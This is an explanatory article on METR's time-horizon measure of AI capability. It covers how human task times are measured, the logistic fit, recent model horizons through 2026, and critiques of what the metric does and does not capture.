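METR's time horizon rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long people take to do them. This includes only the time spent on the task itself, so a task that takes an expert two hours is a two-hour task, even if the expert studied for ten years beforehand. Cotra's effective horizon length instead measures how much experience it takes to judge a change during training.

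### From Ngo's proposal to METR's curve

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that people stop treating AGI as a single threshold. He proposed calling a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get only time t for each, with no time limit on the system itself. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts on most cognitive tasks even if they had a month for each. Ngo thought AI had reached about one second, and guessed very roughly that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, reaching several days around 2030.

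METR also measures tasks by how long they take people, but its test is easier to pass than Ngo's. A system has to succeed only half the time, and the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A horizon of several hours on those tasks therefore doesn't make a system a several-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

METR fits this formula to each system's results:

P(success) = logistic(a × (log h − log t))

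- **P(success)** is the system's chance of completing a task.
- **t** is the time human experts take over that task.
- **h** is the system's time horizon.
- **a** is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
- **logistic(x)** is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI also uses for its index.

log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings between the task's human time t and the horizon h. Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores, whereas METR uses the logarithm of the human time as a task's difficulty.

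For example, a system might have a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, which is about average according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the system's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. On a 16-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, it is 23%. The system has an 80% chance of success on a 48-minute task, which is a fifth as long as the horizon.

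The drop can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.4. Compared with a typical model with the same 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 was less reliable on short tasks and more reliable on long ones.

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

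### Whose hours they are

METR pays contractors to do the tasks and times them. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and those who do the software tasks have more experience than those who do the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. The contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR leaves out failed attempts, explaining that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models. According to ErnestScribbler, taking the failures into account would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. METR did correct for failure when it estimated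 horizons from other organisations' benchmarks. People had completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests the use of a computer through its screen, so METR divided their times by 0.72.

The contractors' failures also make it harder to claim that a model has overtaken people. METR's formula would give the contractors a time horizon of only about an hour and a half if they were scored as a model. That doesn't mean professional programmers can't do two-hour tasks. METR considers these results a weak measure of human reliability, partly because the contractors had too little incentive to keep going.

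A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### The latest horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Here are five of them:

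| Model | Horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. Because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 was 89 days.

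Estimates became less reliable as models approached the longest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. The human times for the longest tasks were also weak, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

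Fitting one curve to all tasks can give a model a worse score for better results. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task time.

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May. METR then added a warning to its chart that its existing tasks could not reliably measure times above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used much longer tasks in an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", and put GPT-6 Astra at a working week.

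The update also covered work that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America, the models produced no useful designs, in the view of METR's staff, when asked to create new tests of AI, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks doesn't carry over to work that needs this kind of judgement.

### Doing a task and having learned to do it

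Two professionals can take very different amounts of time to do the same work. METR gave its contractors some tasks from maintaining its own code, and its own engineers were about ten times faster. A newcomer first has to find out how the code is organised, which the maintainers learned months or years earlier. A model with a horizon of ten hours based on the contractors' times would therefore have a horizon of about one hour based on the maintainers' times.

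METR's task times therefore include some learning, because the contractor gets to know the code during the task, but they exclude the years the contractor spent learning to program. A model's horizon also excludes its training, so two models with a four-hour horizon could have needed very different amounts of data to reach it.

Byrnes raised this problem in reply to Ngo. He had worked on the early design of a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser, and spent a month or two working out how to think about it. After that, if somebody suggested a less powerful laser, he could immediately list the effects on performance and some ways to deal with them. The task took him a few seconds, but an equally clever engineer without those months couldn't have done it that quickly, and perhaps not even in a day.

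He preferred a question from Cal Newport's *Deep Work*: how many months would it take to train a bright new graduate with no background in the field to do this task? For a language model, he would replace the graduate with somebody who had read the whole internet. Ngo replied that graduates could do many things without any training that the AI of 2023 couldn't do. He also thought his own scale covered the lidar case, since a month of original research on lidar is a one-month task.

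Ngo's reply works if the task is the whole month of research, but if the task is only to answer the question about the laser, the measurement leaves out that month. Employers pay for both the research and the answer. A new hire who can finish any self-contained job in a day may still be much less useful than a colleague who has been on the project for a year, and METR's horizon measures only usefulness on self-contained jobs.

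Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain unable to do unusual programming tasks, the kind a well-read person would have to puzzle over for weeks. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is evidence against that, but not conclusive, because a long task isn't necessarily unfamiliar. Byrnes gave the example of summarising a 10,000-page book, which would take a person a month but which he expected AI to manage soon.

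### Why the trend is exponential

AI time horizons double every few months, but some of the curve's shape may come from how people's working times grow with task difficulty, so AI's ability may not be growing as fast as the curve suggests.

Suppose that each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs. Problems at level 1 take a minute, at level 2 two minutes, and at level 11 about 17 hours. A program that gains exactly one level every year is improving steadily, yet its time horizon doubles every year. Lewis proposes a general version of this:

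human time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

Under this formula, a less able person takes the same multiple of a more able person's time on every task. That fits the tenfold gap between METR's contractors and its own engineers, and research on tests, where people's completion times typically differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes. If the formula is right, a task's length can only be stated for a particular group of people.

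METR's results can also be plotted as the percentage of its tasks that a model solves. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points. A rise from 50% to 70% therefore multiplies the horizon by about ten, though few people would call a programmer who solves 70% of a set of tasks ten times better than one who solves 50%.

Lewis's formula also helps interpret the jump from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 719. In minutes, the increase is larger than all earlier progress in AI, but it looks ordinary when measured in doublings, at 1.3 compared with about nine between GPT-3.5, at 30 seconds, and Opus 4.5.

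Part of the jump may be noise, and at 80% success the update adds only about 40% of what came before. But the step between two better-measured models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, was also larger than everything before it, at both levels of success.

A defender of the horizon can answer that time isn't an arbitrary scale. It has a true zero, and METR measured the human times separately from the models' results, so nothing in the method guaranteed exponential progress. Employers also pay for labour by the hour. At the same hourly rate, an eight-hour job costs twice as much as a four-hour one, so a system that can do the longer job replaces twice as much paid work each time it succeeds.

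This is a good defence of the horizon as a measure of how much human work a single task contains, but it doesn't make the horizon a measure of ability, or even a direct measure of economic value. While the best horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working programmers went from a 20% slowdown with AI to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. However, there is no better reason to treat the steps on Lewis's logarithmic scale as equal, since that also depends on an assumption about ability. Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises roughly evenly with the logarithm of human time, except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty for AI is itself estimated with a statistical model.

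METR has also tried to compare AI and human work directly in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. Below that budget, the AI is the better buy. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and had spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. This measure counts how much improvement the money buys, whereas the time horizon records only success or failure.

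The dispute also concerns the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while most of the others require many steps in a row, so small differences in accuracy per step lead to large differences in completion rates. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it only 36% of the time. Progress seemed to accelerate at about the time models were moving from single actions to multi-step tasks, so Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration came from the change of tasks. This is plausible, but it can't explain the gains made since then, because the best models had moved past single actions long before.

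### Other kinds of work

METR estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks in July 2025, mostly from published scores. The results are noisy, and the horizons themselves are long out of date, but they show how widely one generation of models could vary:

| Kind of work | Time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
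| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

A model with a 100-minute horizon on software tasks would have had a horizon of one to two and a half minutes on computer-use tasks. Some of this gap came from clicking in the wrong place, which caused three quarters of the failures examined in OSWorld.

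The method stops working for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but only because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. A person can also skip to the relevant part, so the video's length doesn't measure how long a person needs. METR decided not to report a horizon when doubling a task's length raised a model's odds of failure by less than about 28%.

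Success rates also vary within a single job. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports figures from OpenAI's research staff. In October 2026, AI agents working without human help completed 46% of assignments estimated to take two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software to run finished models.

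METR's curve, drawn through the two October figures, gives a horizon of a little over two hours at 50% success and about 16 minutes at 80%. After adjusting for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI. He gets nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates like those in METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

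Much of this difference could come from whose time is being measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, so they would naturally estimate an assignment's length as the time an insider would need, while METR's times come from outsiders. If insiders are ten times faster, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, which is less than two doublings. The rest could come from real work being messier than a test with automatic marking, since METR has found that AI does worse on messy tasks. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious, because a constant difference between insider and outsider times can't explain it.

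A time horizon therefore means little without the success rate, the kind of task and the people whose time was measured. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of "nearly five hours" was correct for software tasks, measured in contractors' time, at a 50% success rate. At 80% success, it was 27 minutes. If maintainers were also ten times faster than outsiders on those tasks, the 80% horizon would be under three minutes of a maintainer's time.
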